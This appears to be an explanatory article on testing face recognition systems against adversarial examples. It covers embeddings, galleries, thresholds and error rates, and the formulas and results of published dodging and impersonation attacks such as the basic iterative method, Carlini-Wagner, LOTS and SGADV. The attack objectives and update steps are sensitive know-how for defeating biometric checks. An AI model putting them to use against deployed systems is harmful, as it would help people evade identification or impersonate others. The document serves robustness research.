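# Testing face recognition systems against adversarial examples: embeddings, galleries and deployed use

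## What does a face recognition system decide, and what counts as fooling it?

Face recognition systems automatically compare images of faces to decide whether they show the same person. Phones use them to unlock, border gates to check travellers against their passports, and licensing offices to find people who apply twice under different names. Almost all current systems rely on deep neural networks. Developers credit these networks for the large gains in accuracy since 2013, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, a test report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021).

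A small, deliberate change to an image's pixels can greatly change a deep network's output. Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example. With faces, the altered image might keep a wanted person out of a search result, or pass one person off as another. Whether the alteration has worked depends on the decision the system bases on the network's output, and face recognition systems make several kinds of decision.

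### From photograph to score

Suppose a camera at an office door photographs a woman called Ana. A detector finds her face and draws a box around it. An alignment step then finds landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and shifts and scales the crop to put them in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) report in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an early and influential network, from 98.87% to 99.63%. Some systems also correct for pose or lighting at this stage.

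The neural network turns the aligned crop into a list of numbers called an embedding. The system tested in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack* (Mahmoudifar, 2026) turns a crop of 160 by 160 pixels into 512 numbers. Training makes embeddings of the same person lie close together and embeddings of different people lie further apart. When Ana joined the firm, the system stored an embedding of her face, called her template. The templates of all enrolled people form the gallery, and the new photograph at the door is the probe.

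Next comes the comparison. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors u and v: it is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from −1 to 1, with higher values for more similar faces. Euclidean distance, ‖u − v‖, is the straight-line distance between the two points, so there a lower value means more similar. Most face networks scale every embedding to length 1, and then the two measures carry the same information:

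‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity

A cosine similarity of 0.60 is therefore a squared distance of 0.80, and ranking a gallery by either measure gives the same order. Raw scores don't carry over from one network to another, though. In *RobFR*, a robustness benchmark, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) computed the best threshold for each of fifteen networks on the same set of photographs. Their squared-distance thresholds ran from 1.083 to 1.683, equivalent to cosine similarities of about 0.46 and 0.16. Two photographs with a cosine similarity of 0.30 would count as the same person under the loosest threshold but not under the strictest.

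### Three decisions and their error rates

Verification, or 1:1 comparison, checks whether a person is who they claim to be. For example, when Ana taps her badge at a door, the software fetches the template stored under her name and compares it with her face. The door opens if the similarity score reaches the threshold.

Identification, or 1:N search, starts without a claimed identity. The software compares the probe with all N templates in the gallery. If everyone who could appear has a template there, the search is closed-set, and the simplest procedure is the nearest-neighbour rule, which returns the person whose template is closest, however far away it is. If people outside the gallery may appear, the search is open-set and also needs a threshold so that it can return nobody.

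Say the office has enrolled three people, Ana, Marek and Chloe, and has set a threshold of 0.60 on cosine similarity. Five people come to the door. All the scores are invented.

| Person at the door | Score against Ana | Score against Marek | Score against Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Marek | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Chloe, badly lit | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Dora, not enrolled | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
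| Emil, not enrolled | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

For 1:1 comparison there are two error rates, which Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* defines in plain terms. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that score below the threshold. The table holds three such comparisons and Chloe's falls short, so FNMR is one in three. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that score at or above the threshold. Here there are twelve, and only Emil against Marek gets through, so FMR is one in twelve. (Papers on attacks often write "false accept rate" for the same thing. Grother and colleagues reserve that name for whole transactions.)

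Searches have their own two error rates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return anybody at or above the threshold. Dora's search returns nobody and Emil's returns Marek, so FPIR is one in two. FMR counts Emil's error against twelve comparisons, while FPIR counts it against two searches, so people running searches can see false alarms every day even when the FMR is tiny. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for enrolled people in which the right person either scores below the threshold or falls outside the top R candidates, where R is the number of candidates somebody will look at. Chloe's search misses her, so FNIR is one in three.

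No threshold is correct for all five people, because Emil scores higher against Marek's template than Chloe does against her own. At 0.65 the door stays shut for both Emil and Chloe, and at 0.50 it opens for both.

Without the threshold, the nearest-neighbour rule identifies Ana, Marek and Chloe correctly, for a "rank-one hit rate" of 100%. It also identifies Dora as Chloe and Emil as Marek, but these errors don't affect the hit rate, which counts only searches for people who are in the gallery. Grother and colleagues call the hit rate the most common summary of an algorithm's quality, and point out that it treats weak and strong matches alike.

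### Attack vocabulary

Kilany and Mahfouz define an adversarial example as an image deliberately altered to mislead a model. They usually describe the change as invisible to people, but invisibility is better left out of the definition because *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), another framework for robustness tests, includes patterned spectacle frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and coloured face masks, all of which anyone could see.

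A test needs a stated limit on how much the image can change, called the perturbation budget. The altered image x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original image and ε is the limit under a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to any single pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For alterations spread over the whole image, Tong and colleagues allowed an ℓ∞ change of 8 steps on the usual 255-step scale. For spectacles, stickers and masks, they allowed the full 255 steps, but only inside a fixed region (the stickers cover about 20% of the image). An attack success rate means very little without its budget, and success rates under these two budgets are not directly comparable.

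Attacks have two main goals. Dodging means preventing a person from matching their own template; Kilany and Mahfouz call this obfuscation, and other writers call it evasion. Impersonation means matching somebody else's template. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, dodging starts from two photographs of one person and pushes the distance between their embeddings above the threshold, while impersonation starts from photographs of two people and pulls the distance below it. Mahmoudifar stresses that the score only has to cross the threshold, so the altered face need not land near the centre of the target's cluster.

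The difficulty of each goal therefore depends partly on how far the unaltered scores are from that threshold. Yang and colleagues write that impersonation is generally harder than dodging. Mahmoudifar found the opposite in a single system with its own threshold, where attacks on different-person pairs succeeded more often than attacks on same-person pairs. These results need not conflict, because a lenient threshold puts different-person pairs closer to acceptance and makes dodging harder, while a strict one does the reverse.

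An attacker's access to the system matters at least as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters and can compute which pixel changes will move the score fastest. A black-box attacker knows neither, but can send many queries to the target and learn from the replies, or compute the altered image on a substitute network and hope that it also fools the target. Tong and colleagues add intermediate cases, where the attacker knows only the training data or only the architecture. Their sticker attack on a FaceNet-based classifier succeeded 1% of the time with no knowledge of the target, 92% with the architecture alone and 100% with full knowledge.

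### One altered image, several verdicts

In the office door example, with the threshold still at 0.60, Ana now presents three altered versions of her photograph, A, B and C. The scores are again invented.

| Image of Ana | Scores: Ana / Marek / Chloe | Claim "I am Ana" | Claim "I am Marek" | Closed-set search | Open-set search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.78 / 0.31 / 0.22 | accepted | refused | Ana | Ana |
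| A | 0.52 / 0.41 / 0.25 | refused | refused | Ana | nobody |
| B | 0.38 / 0.47 / 0.20 | refused | refused | Marek | nobody |
| C | 0.64 / 0.69 / 0.21 | accepted | accepted | Marek | Marek, then Ana |

Image A dodges verification and the open-set search, but the closed-set search still returns Ana because her template remains the nearest. Image B impersonates Marek only in the closed-set search. A researcher who counted changes of nearest neighbour would record a successful impersonation, even though the real door would stay shut. Image C opens the door under Marek's name, but it would also open it under Ana's, so it fails to dodge verification.

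A verification system is fooled when the one score it checks falls on the wrong side of the threshold, and the rest of the gallery is irrelevant. In a closed-set search, only the order of the scores matters, so dodging succeeds when anyone else ranks first, and impersonation succeeds when the chosen person does. An open-set search uses both the threshold and the ranking. Impersonation succeeds only if the target's score reaches the threshold and ranks high enough for the system to return it. Dodging succeeds if the attacker's own identity either scores below the threshold or drops out of the returned list.

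The length of that list can also change whether an image counts as fooling the system. If the open-set system returns only its best candidate, image C makes it return Marek instead of Ana, but if it shows a guard two candidates, Ana is still on the screen. According to Grother and colleagues, police investigators commonly work with long lists and a threshold of zero. Under those conditions, image A would achieve nothing and image B very little.

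Published definitions do not always distinguish these cases. Tong and colleagues define dodging as having one's face misidentified as some other arbitrary face. That fits a closed-set search, where every probe receives a name, but in an open-set search it would exclude an empty result, the most natural form of success. Their experiments on embeddings use a looser definition, shared by Yang and colleagues, that counts any failure to match the person's gallery photograph. Yang and colleagues test only verification, because it has a standard protocol, and suggest that the results can serve as a guide to identification. But images A and B have identical results in verification and different ones in a closed-set search, so verification results can be a misleading guide.

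A cruder way to dodge recognition is to keep the software from producing a template, for example by covering the face with a scarf. Grother and colleagues count a search as a miss whenever the software produces no template, whether because it found no face or because it crashed. A test of the embedding's weakness should report these failures separately, though an operator will still care about them.

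### Why classifier accuracy is the wrong measure

Much of the research on adversarial examples developed around image classifiers, and some face recognition research also tests classifiers. These systems produce one score for each person in the training set, and their accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct person's score is highest. This measure is clear and easy to compute, but few operators use this kind of system.

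The people in a real gallery are mostly people whose faces the network never saw in training. An embedding system can enrol Ana by storing one vector, whereas a classifier needs an output for her and photographs to train it on. Operators rarely do such training. Grother and colleagues keep each algorithm fixed throughout their tests because installed software normally behaves that way, and they describe on-site training with customer data as atypical. Accuracy on training identities therefore doesn't measure how well the network distinguishes people it wasn't trained on.

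The operator also chooses a threshold, which a classifier's accuracy does not take into account. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) plots false match rate against threshold so that operators can choose a rate that suits the security needs of their application. Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day and has enough staff to review ten cases an hour. It might set its threshold for an FPIR of 0.024, which would produce up to 240 false alarms a day, or 24 hours of reviewing.

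Their results on a gallery of 12 million police photographs show how much this choice matters. The best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches. With the threshold set so that one in a thousand searches for people not in the gallery returned a false match, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of enrolled people, and all the others in the comparison missed more than 8%. These figures date from March 2021, and the algorithms have changed since then.

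The measured success of an attack also depends on the threshold, which studies set differently. Yang and colleagues set each threshold to its best value on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public set of photographs of well-known people. Tong and colleagues set theirs so that one different-person comparison in a thousand passes. NIST's current 1:1 test has a default FMR of one in a million, as Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports. An impersonation that succeeds at one in a thousand may well fail at one in a million, even with the same network and altered image.

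Finally, a high score on ordinary photographs doesn't show how a system will handle photographs chosen to cause errors. Kilany and Mahfouz put the best LFW accuracy above 99.8%, and Grother and colleagues regard LFW as an easy task even for ordinary, unaltered faces. The fifteen networks in the *RobFR* benchmark all scored between 98.2% and 99.7% on LFW, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the more accurate training methods had not substantially improved robustness.

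FMR and FPIR do not show how well a system resists attack if testers measure them only on ordinary images. The false positives in NIST's searches come largely from twins, siblings and lookalikes, and the misses largely from ageing and poor photographs. At one threshold that Grother and colleagues discuss, the implied false match rate for a single comparison is about one in five billion. That rate describes strangers who happened to be in the data, and it does not limit what an attacker can achieve by adjusting pixels until the score is high enough. The international standard for biometric performance testing, ISO/IEC 19795-1, defines the error rates but excludes deliberate attacks from its scope, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting*. Testers therefore need to measure robustness separately, using the system's real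 threshold and a stated attacker.

### Two meanings of "closed-set"

Tong and colleagues call a system "closed-set" when everyone in the test was also in the training set, which in practice means a classifier. This sense of the term, common in the attack literature, doesn't concern whether the system may encounter people who aren't enrolled. Verification also works differently in these systems, which classify both photographs and check whether the two names agree. Their "open-set" systems are embedding systems, tested on people absent from training.

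The two usages can give opposite labels to one system. If only Ana, Marek and Chloe can ever reach the office door, and the office bought a ready-made network that wasn't trained on their faces, its search is closed-set in the biometric sense and the system is open-set in the sense of Tong and colleagues. Their finding that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones is about embeddings and classifiers, so it doesn't show whether a search becomes safer when everybody is enrolled.

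From here on, "closed-set" and "open-set" describe only searches. A search is closed-set if the person is certain to be in the gallery, and open-set if they might not be. A network with one output per training identity is a "classifier system", and one that compares embeddings is an "embedding system", even if the original paper used a different term.

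## How does fooling a gallery match differ from fooling a classifier?

A classifier system and an embedding system can be nearly identical. In both, the last internal layer of a deep network produces a vector that describes the face, and only the scoring or matching step after it differs. An attacker therefore has to move the same vector in both systems, but to a different place in each.

### Two objectives

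Let f(x) be the embedding of image x, a vector of length 1, and let Z(x, i) be a classifier's score for person i. An attacker fools the classifier by changing the order of the scores. An altered image x′ of person y succeeds if Z(x′, j) > Z(x′, y) for some other person j. To pass for a particular victim, the attacker must make that victim's score the highest.

An embedding system has no such scores, so the attacker works on a distance instead. Yang and colleagues write D(x′, r) for the squared distance ‖f(x′) − f(r)‖² between the altered image and a reference photograph r. The two goals are then:

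dodging: maximise D(x′, r) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where r shows the same person as x

impersonation: minimise D(x′, r) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where r shows the victim

Either attack succeeds once D crosses the match threshold δ. If the attacker knows the stored template, it takes the place of f(r).

These formulas describe 1:1 comparison. For an open-set search that returns only its best candidate, let b be the victim's template and τ the threshold, now as a cosine similarity. Impersonation then requires

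b · f(x′) ≥ max( τ, the largest t · f(x′) over all other templates t )

Without τ, this is the condition for a closed-set search. It has the same form as the classifier's condition, with templates in place of the classifier's internal vectors.

### How an attack computes the image

With white-box access, an attacker can calculate how much D would rise if each pixel value rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient, ∇D. The basic iterative method starts from the original photograph and repeats one small step:

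xₙ₊₁ = clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇D(xₙ, r)) )

For impersonation, the plus becomes a minus. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value moves up or down by α. The clip operation then keeps each value within ε of the original. In their white-box tests, Yang and colleagues took 20 steps of 1.5ε/20 each. With ε set to 8 on the 255-step scale, each step is 0.6 and the steps total 12, so a pixel value can reach its limit and still move back if the slope changes direction. Other attacks use a different step. In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) follow the gradient itself rather than its sign, towards any feature vector they choose.

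A careless test can make a system look perfectly robust to a dodging attack. If r is the same file that the attack starts from, D is at its minimum of zero and the gradient is also zero, so the attack never changes the image. Using a second photograph of the same person avoids this problem, as does making a small random change to the image at the start.

The Carlini and Wagner attack, which takes its name from its two inventors, has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that works. Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, give the version for classifiers, which for a victim v amounts to minimising

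‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( largest Z(x′, i) over i ≠ v, minus Z(x′, v), −κ )

The squared norm keeps the change small. The term after c penalises the image while anyone else outscores the victim, and the penalty keeps falling until the victim leads by κ. The constant c sets how much extra change the attacker will accept to get closer to that lead.

Since an embedding system lacks those scores, Yang and colleagues rewrote the penalty around the match threshold. For dodging, their attack minimises

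‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( δ − D(x′, r), 0 )

and turning the difference round, to D(x′, r) − δ, gives the version for impersonation. As soon as D passes δ the penalty is zero, and all remaining effort goes into shrinking the change. Of the attacks they compared under the ℓ2 norm, this one found the smallest changes. For a network with the ResNet50 architecture, half of the photographs needed a root-mean-square change of 0.79 steps per pixel value or less for dodging. A cruder attack that takes one large gradient step needed 1.53. A tester who ran only the one-step attack would have judged this network nearly twice as robust as it was.

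### Crossing the threshold and going further

The smallest successful change measures how much alteration a system tolerates, but it is a poor model of an attacker who doesn't know which photograph the system has enrolled. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied such an attacker in *Similarity-based Gray-box Adversarial Attack Against Deep Face Recognition*. The attacker knows the network and has a photograph of the victim, but not the enrolled one. They made 1,580 altered images from ten photographs each of 158 people, and tried each image against the victim's nine other photographs.

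The researchers first adapted four standard classifier attacks, using an objective that stops changing once the score crosses the threshold. Three of the four always succeeded against the photograph that guided them. Against other photographs of the same victim, on a FaceNet system, the four succeeded between 10.7% and 22.7% of the time. The researchers' own attack, SGADV, keeps reducing the distance until it stops falling, and it succeeded 98.7% of the time. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.2967, the adapted Carlini and Wagner attack stopped at an average of 0.2965 from the photograph it aimed at, while SGADV reached 0.0032. Getting this close required a more visible change to the image. SGADV's images had an average structural similarity of 0.855, where 1 means an identical picture, compared with 0.999 for Carlini and Wagner.

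Their explanation rests on the triangle inequality. An image within the threshold distance of one photograph of the victim may be up to twice that distance from another. They treat all distances in that range as equally likely and so predict success about half the time, far above the 10.7% to 22.7% they measured. A calculation with cosine similarity fits the results better. Suppose the threshold is 0.40, and the known photograph of the victim has a similarity of 0.70 to the enrolled one. If an altered image reaches only 0.40 with the known photograph, and the rest of it is unrelated to the enrolled photograph, its similarity to the enrolled one is about 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, and the system rejects it. An image that reaches 0.99 with the known photograph gets about 0.69 with the enrolled one and passes easily.

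Massoli and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they reused attacks made against a classifier. They fitted a 500-person classifier to a face network, attacked it, and used the altered images in 1:1 comparisons of the same network's embeddings. Untargeted Carlini and Wagner images, which aim for any wrong identity, raised the share of different-person pairs above the match threshold only from 8.0% to 9.3%. An untargeted attack on the embeddings themselves, which could change each pixel value by at most 5, raised the share from 19.9% to 81.5%.

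The gap is large, but it combines the effects of two differences. The Carlini and Wagner attack uses a different objective, and it stops at the smallest change that fools the classifier, so nothing pushes the altered image far into any one person's region. The targeted figures for this attack are harder to interpret because 50.5% of the different-person pairs scored above the threshold before any alteration, against about 4% in the comparable experiments, and the attack lowered the share to 34.9%.

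### A softmax layer is already a nearest-prototype rule

The difference between the two kinds of system can look bigger than it is. A classifier's last step, the softmax layer, holds a weight vector wᵢ and a single number bᵢ, the bias, for each training identity. It computes

Z(x, i) = wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ

and converts the scores to probabilities in a way that preserves their order. Rearranging the earlier formula that links distance and dot product gives

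wᵢ · f(x) = ½ ( ‖wᵢ‖² + ‖f(x)‖² − ‖f(x) − wᵢ‖² )

The length of f(x) is the same whichever person the layer is scoring. If all the weight vectors also have equal length and every bias is zero, only the last term differs between people, and the highest score goes to the person whose weight vector is nearest to f(x). The classifier is then a nearest-neighbour rule whose stored points, or prototypes, come from training instead of enrolment. CosFace and ArcFace, two training methods common in face recognition, fix the lengths and drop the biases, so the equivalence is exact for them. In an ordinary softmax layer, a person with a longer weight vector or a larger bias scores higher at the same distance, which shifts the borders between people.

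Suppose a developer replaces the softmax layer with a gallery. Templates take the place of the weight vectors, and the developer may also add a threshold, but the network that computes f(x) doesn't change. If a template is an average of several unit vectors, the developer has to rescale it for the equivalence to hold, because the average is shorter than 1.

Let J be the table of the network's slopes at x, that is, how fast each number in the embedding changes with each pixel value. All the decisions so far depend on a dot product v · f(x) for some direction v. To move a classifier from person i to person j, v is wⱼ − wᵢ. To match Marek's template b, it is b, to get away from Ana's template a, it is −a, and to change the nearest neighbour from Ana to Marek, it is b − a. In every case the gradient with respect to the image is Jᵀv. If the score has to change by m, then for small changes the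 least alteration under the ℓ2 norm is roughly

m / ‖Jᵀv‖

Installing a gallery changes m and v but not J. A particular attack may become easier or harder, depending on where the templates lie, but storing vectors and comparing distances does not make the network less sensitive to changes in the pixels.

### One probe, four goals

We can calculate how much the matching rule matters in a small case. Ana's unaltered probe has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with her own template a and 0.10 with Marek's template b. The two templates have a similarity of 0.05, and the threshold is now 0.40. All vectors have length 1, so an attack can only turn the probe's vector, and each goal requires a minimum turn.

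Cosines of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10 correspond to angles of 45.57°, 66.42° and 84.26°. To dodge her own template in a 1:1 comparison, Ana must widen the angle to a from 45.57° to just over 66.42°, a turn of 20.85°. To impersonate Marek in a 1:1 comparison, she must narrow the angle to b from 84.26° to 66.42°, a turn of 17.84°.

The probe becomes nearer to b than to a when it crosses the border between the two templates, which is the set of vectors f for which (a − b) · f = 0. At the start this dot product is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. The vector a − b has length √(2 − 2 × 0.05) ≈ 1.378, so the angle between the probe and the border is arcsin(0.60 / 1.378), or 25.80°.

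| Ana's goal | Condition on the altered probe | Smallest turn |
|---|---|---|
| Match Marek's template (1:1) | cosine with b at least 0.40 | 17.84° |
| Stop matching her own template (1:1) | cosine with a below 0.40 | 20.85° |
| Have Marek as nearest neighbour | cosine with b above cosine with a | 25.80° |
| Match Marek and stop matching herself | b at least 0.40 and a below 0.40 | 26.14° |

If Ana turns her probe straight towards b by 17.84°, it matches Marek in a 1:1 comparison, but a search would still return Ana because the probe's similarity to her own template is 0.66. Being enrolled means she has to turn it another 8° to get Marek's name out of the search. Where the shortest route crosses the border between the two identities, her probe has a similarity of 0.444 with both templates, which is above the threshold. Just past the border, an open-set search that returns one name would therefore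 give Marek's, while a 1:1 check would still accept her as herself.

An attacker who isn't enrolled has no template of their own to outrank. Emil, for example, isn't enrolled, and his probe also has a similarity of 0.10 with b. If no other template outranks Marek's, an open-set search returns Marek after the probe turns by 17.84°, the same angle that a 1:1 comparison requires. A closed-set search, which shouldn't be used on someone who isn't enrolled, may return Marek without any turn. Other people's templates may still outrank the victim's, and how often they do depends on the gallery's size.

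The example also explains two results in Massoli and colleagues' experiments that seem inconsistent. They built a gallery of 500 people, each with an averaged template, and altered probes until the nearest template belonged to a chosen victim. When they limited the change to 5 per pixel value, this succeeded for 95.6% of the images. But when they compared the altered images with ordinary photographs of the people actually shown, only 18.9% of the pairs fell below the 1:1 threshold, up from 5.4% without an attack. Most of the altered images were therefore nearest to the victim's template but still matched the person they showed, as Ana's does at the border.

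Of the two 1:1 attacks in the table, dodging also needs the larger turn, although Yang and colleagues remark that impersonation is generally harder. Their own white-box measurements agree with the example. With the Carlini and Wagner attack, the median change was smaller for impersonation than for dodging on fourteen of the fifteen ordinary networks. The exception was FaceNet, whose threshold equals a cosine of about 0.42, one of the strictest in the set. That fits, because a stricter threshold means an impersonator's embedding has to move further. But impersonation still needed the smaller change on the network with the strictest threshold, about 0.46, so thresholds can't be the whole explanation.

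### From degrees to pixels

A perturbation budget limits the change to the image, and the angles above describe the change to the embedding. A Lipschitz constant connects the two. It is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of images. In words, the embedding never moves more than L units for each unit of change in the image. A turn through an angle θ carries the tip of a unit vector a straight-line distance of 2 sin(θ/2). Putting this on the left and dividing by L gives

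‖x′ − x‖ ≥ 2 sin(θ/2) / L

For Ana's probe, matching Marek requires an image change with an ℓ2 norm of at least 0.310/L, dodging her own template at least 0.362/L, and making Marek the nearest neighbour at least 0.447/L. If L were 10, dodging would need a change of at least 0.036. These bounds hold for every possible attack, which experiments with particular attacks cannot establish.

In practice the bound is often far too low to be useful. L describes the network's steepest response to any image in any direction, and the response near Ana's photograph may be much gentler. An attack must also move the embedding closer to Marek, and even the steepest response may not do that.

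L is itself hard to compute. The simple method multiplies together a constant for each layer of the network, which can greatly overestimate L because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged, and the next layer does the opposite, each has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. But the two layers together only double both numbers, so their true combined constant is 2. With twenty such alternating layers, the product is about a million and the true constant is 1,024, which makes the bound on the image change about a thousand times too small.

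Scaling the embedding to length 1 adds another complication, because if the network's raw output vector is very short, a tiny change in it can reverse its direction. A useful constant therefore also needs a guarantee that the raw vector never gets too short. Certified defences try to provide tighter bounds of this kind.

An attack gives a lower bound on L, the most the embedding can move per unit of image change. If an attack moves the embedding by 0.362 with an image change of 0.1, then L is at least 3.62. L could still be larger, just as a better attack could succeed where one has failed.

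### What research on nearest neighbours adds

Researchers have separately studied whether nearest-neighbour rules resist adversarial examples better than neural networks do. Much of this work concerns the k-nearest-neighbour rule, or kNN, which finds the k stored examples closest to the input and takes a majority vote of their labels. The results depend heavily on whether distance is measured between raw pixels or between features that a network has learned.

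*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) uses distances between raw inputs. It defines the robustness radius of a classifier at a point x as the distance from x to the closest input that gets a different label. Its theorems describe how this radius behaves in two-class problems as the number of stored examples, n, grows.

If k stays fixed as the number of examples grows, the radius shrinks to zero wherever both labels have some chance of being correct. With enough examples, there will be a point very near x whose k nearest neighbours all have one label, and another whose neighbours all have the other. If k grows at least in proportion to √(d n log n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of training examples, these chance groupings average out and the rule becomes as robust as the best possible classifier for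 the data. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, that expression comes to about 22,700 neighbours, ignoring an unknown constant factor. The three researchers say such values are too high to use in practice.

Neither theorem applies directly to a face gallery. The negative result depends on overlap between labels, which is mostly absent here because a clear photograph of Ana shows only Ana. The paper's appendix proves that kNN can be both accurate and robust well inside regions without overlap. The positive result depends on a vote among neighbors, which can't work in a gallery with one template per person because the second-nearest template always belongs to somebody else.

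The paper also proposes a more robust rule for k = 1, which deletes stored examples until any two with different labels are at least a chosen distance apart. On two of three small datasets, it beat the ordinary rule at every attack size. On MNIST digits, it did slightly worse against small changes and better against large ones. An operator could use the same distance check to find mislabelled enrolment photographs, but applying the full rule to a gallery would delete photographs of different customers who look alike.

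Suppose a system gives each input the label of the nearest stored example, and an input is at distance p from its own example and at a larger distance q from the nearest example with another label. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by s raises p by at most s and lowers q by at most s, so the label can't change while s < (q − p)/2. If the system compares raw pixels, s is the size of the change to the image, so the bound applies to the image directly. If it compares embeddings, s is the distance the embedding moves, and the label is guaranteed only for image changes smaller than (q − p)/(2L), where L is the most the embedding can move per unit of change to the image.

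*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) tries to get robustness from learned features by checking more than one layer. At each layer of a trained classifier, the method finds the training images whose internal vectors are closest to the input's. If an altered panda's neighbours are pandas in the early layers and school buses in the later ones, the mismatch is a warning. The method counts the neighbours whose labels differ from the final label and compares this count with counts from a set of ordinary images. This gives a "credibility" score, which should be low for adversarial examples. Papernot and McDaniel reported that existing attacks did produce low scores, and that attacks designed for their method often had to change what the picture visibly showed.

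Votes change in jumps, so the vote count has no useful gradient. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) built a stronger attack by replacing each jump with a smooth curve, then using gradient steps to pull the image towards a group of training images from another class. They tested it on MNIST against a deep kNN system with 75 neighbours at each of four layers, which had 98.83% accuracy on unaltered digits. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 17.44%, and at 0.3 it reached zero. The adaptive attack from the original deep kNN paper, which imitates a single training image in the first layer only, had left accuracy at 88.91% under the same 0.2 limit.

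The credibility score helped, but rejecting every image that scored below 0.1 cut accuracy on ordinary digits to 91.15%. Even then, 28% of the adversarial examples at a budget of 0.2 got through, although the attack wasn't designed to raise the score. The paper shows the neighbours at each layer for only one example. In the early layers, most neighbours had the correct label, but in the final layer almost all had the wrong one. A face gallery compares vectors from the end of the network, so it has no early-layer neighbours that could reveal an attack.

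The same experiments also tested ordinary kNN on raw pixels, which appeared harder to fool than deep kNN. Its accuracy fell only from 95.74% to 85.14% at a budget of 0.2. When the attack had no fixed budget, the changes that fooled raw-pixel kNN had an average ℓ2 norm of 6.57, against 2.16 for deep kNN. Some of this apparent robustness may be due to how the test was done. The researchers suspected that a per-pixel limit is a poor fit for a rule based on Euclidean distance, and their attack turned out to be weaker than it could have been.

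A follow-up paper, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020), compared attacks with an exact method on a two-digit problem with k = 1. The exact method took 30 hours and found an average smallest change of 2.48. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack needed 3.43, overstating robustness by 39%, and an improved version needed 2.75 after five minutes. The paper also tested the improved attack on several defences that combine kNN with a network. One of these searches only the layer just before the output, which makes it the closest design to a face gallery in this literature. None of the defences appeared more robust than a network trained on adversarial examples. These systems still only loosely resemble face recognition, because they sort digits into ten classes they were trained on, with thousands of stored examples per class.

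Training on adversarial examples changes J, which a gallery does not change, and its effect on face embeddings is much larger than any shown for the nearest-neighbour rule. Yang and colleagues measured how much each pixel value had to change before the basic iterative method succeeded at dodging in a 1:1 comparison. The median was between 1.06 and 1.78 steps out of 255 for the fifteen ordinary networks, and between 9.83 and 10.59 for six networks trained on adversarial examples, under the same kind of distance threshold. Those six networks were also much worse at recognising unaltered faces, with accuracies between 85.0% and 91.3% on LFW photographs.

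## What have direct comparisons of classifiers and embedding systems found?

Two research groups have compared attacks on classifier systems and embedding systems, and both concluded that embedding systems are easier to fool. Rozsa and colleagues did so in 2016 with their LOTS attack, and Tong and colleagues in 2021 as part of *FACESEC*. But the two kinds of system performed different tasks in both studies, so an attack had to achieve something different on each, which makes the shared conclusion weaker than it looks.

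### One network used both ways

Rozsa and colleagues tested whether replacing a classifier's last layer with a gallery makes a system harder to attack. They used VGG Face, a public network trained to tell 2,622 people apart. The complete network, which has one output per person, served as the classifier. For the embedding version, they averaged the vectors of up to 50 photographs of each person into a template and kept a similar number of photographs as probes.

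They compared every probe with every template, which gave about 341 million different-person comparisons, and chose thresholds that wrongly accepted one in a thousand of these as matches. One version of the system used Euclidean distance, with a threshold of 630.46, and another used cosine similarity, with a threshold of about 0.846. They did not scale the vectors to a common length, so the two measures could rank the same faces differently.

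LOTS is short for "layerwise origin-target synthesis". It changes a photograph until the vector inside the network imitates a chosen target t, such as a victim's template. If g is the gradient of ½‖t − f(x′)‖² with respect to the image, each step is

x′ ← clip( x′ − g / max|g| )

Dividing by the largest entry of g means that each step changes the most influential pixel value by 1/255 of its range and the others by less. LOTS then rounds a copy of the image to whole pixel values and checks whether the copy fools the system. If it doesn't, the attack continues from the unrounded image so that small changes can add up. It stops at the first success or after 500 steps.

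Six of the twelve attackers were among VGG Face's 2,622 people and six were outsiders. Each attacker had one photograph and tried to impersonate everyone else in the dataset, so every experiment consisted of 31,458 attempts. Two experiments targeted the classifier. One used LOTS to imitate the output that would give the victim all of the probability, and the other used it to imitate the victim's template. Two more experiments targeted the embedding systems, using LOTS to imitate the template until the distance passed the match threshold.

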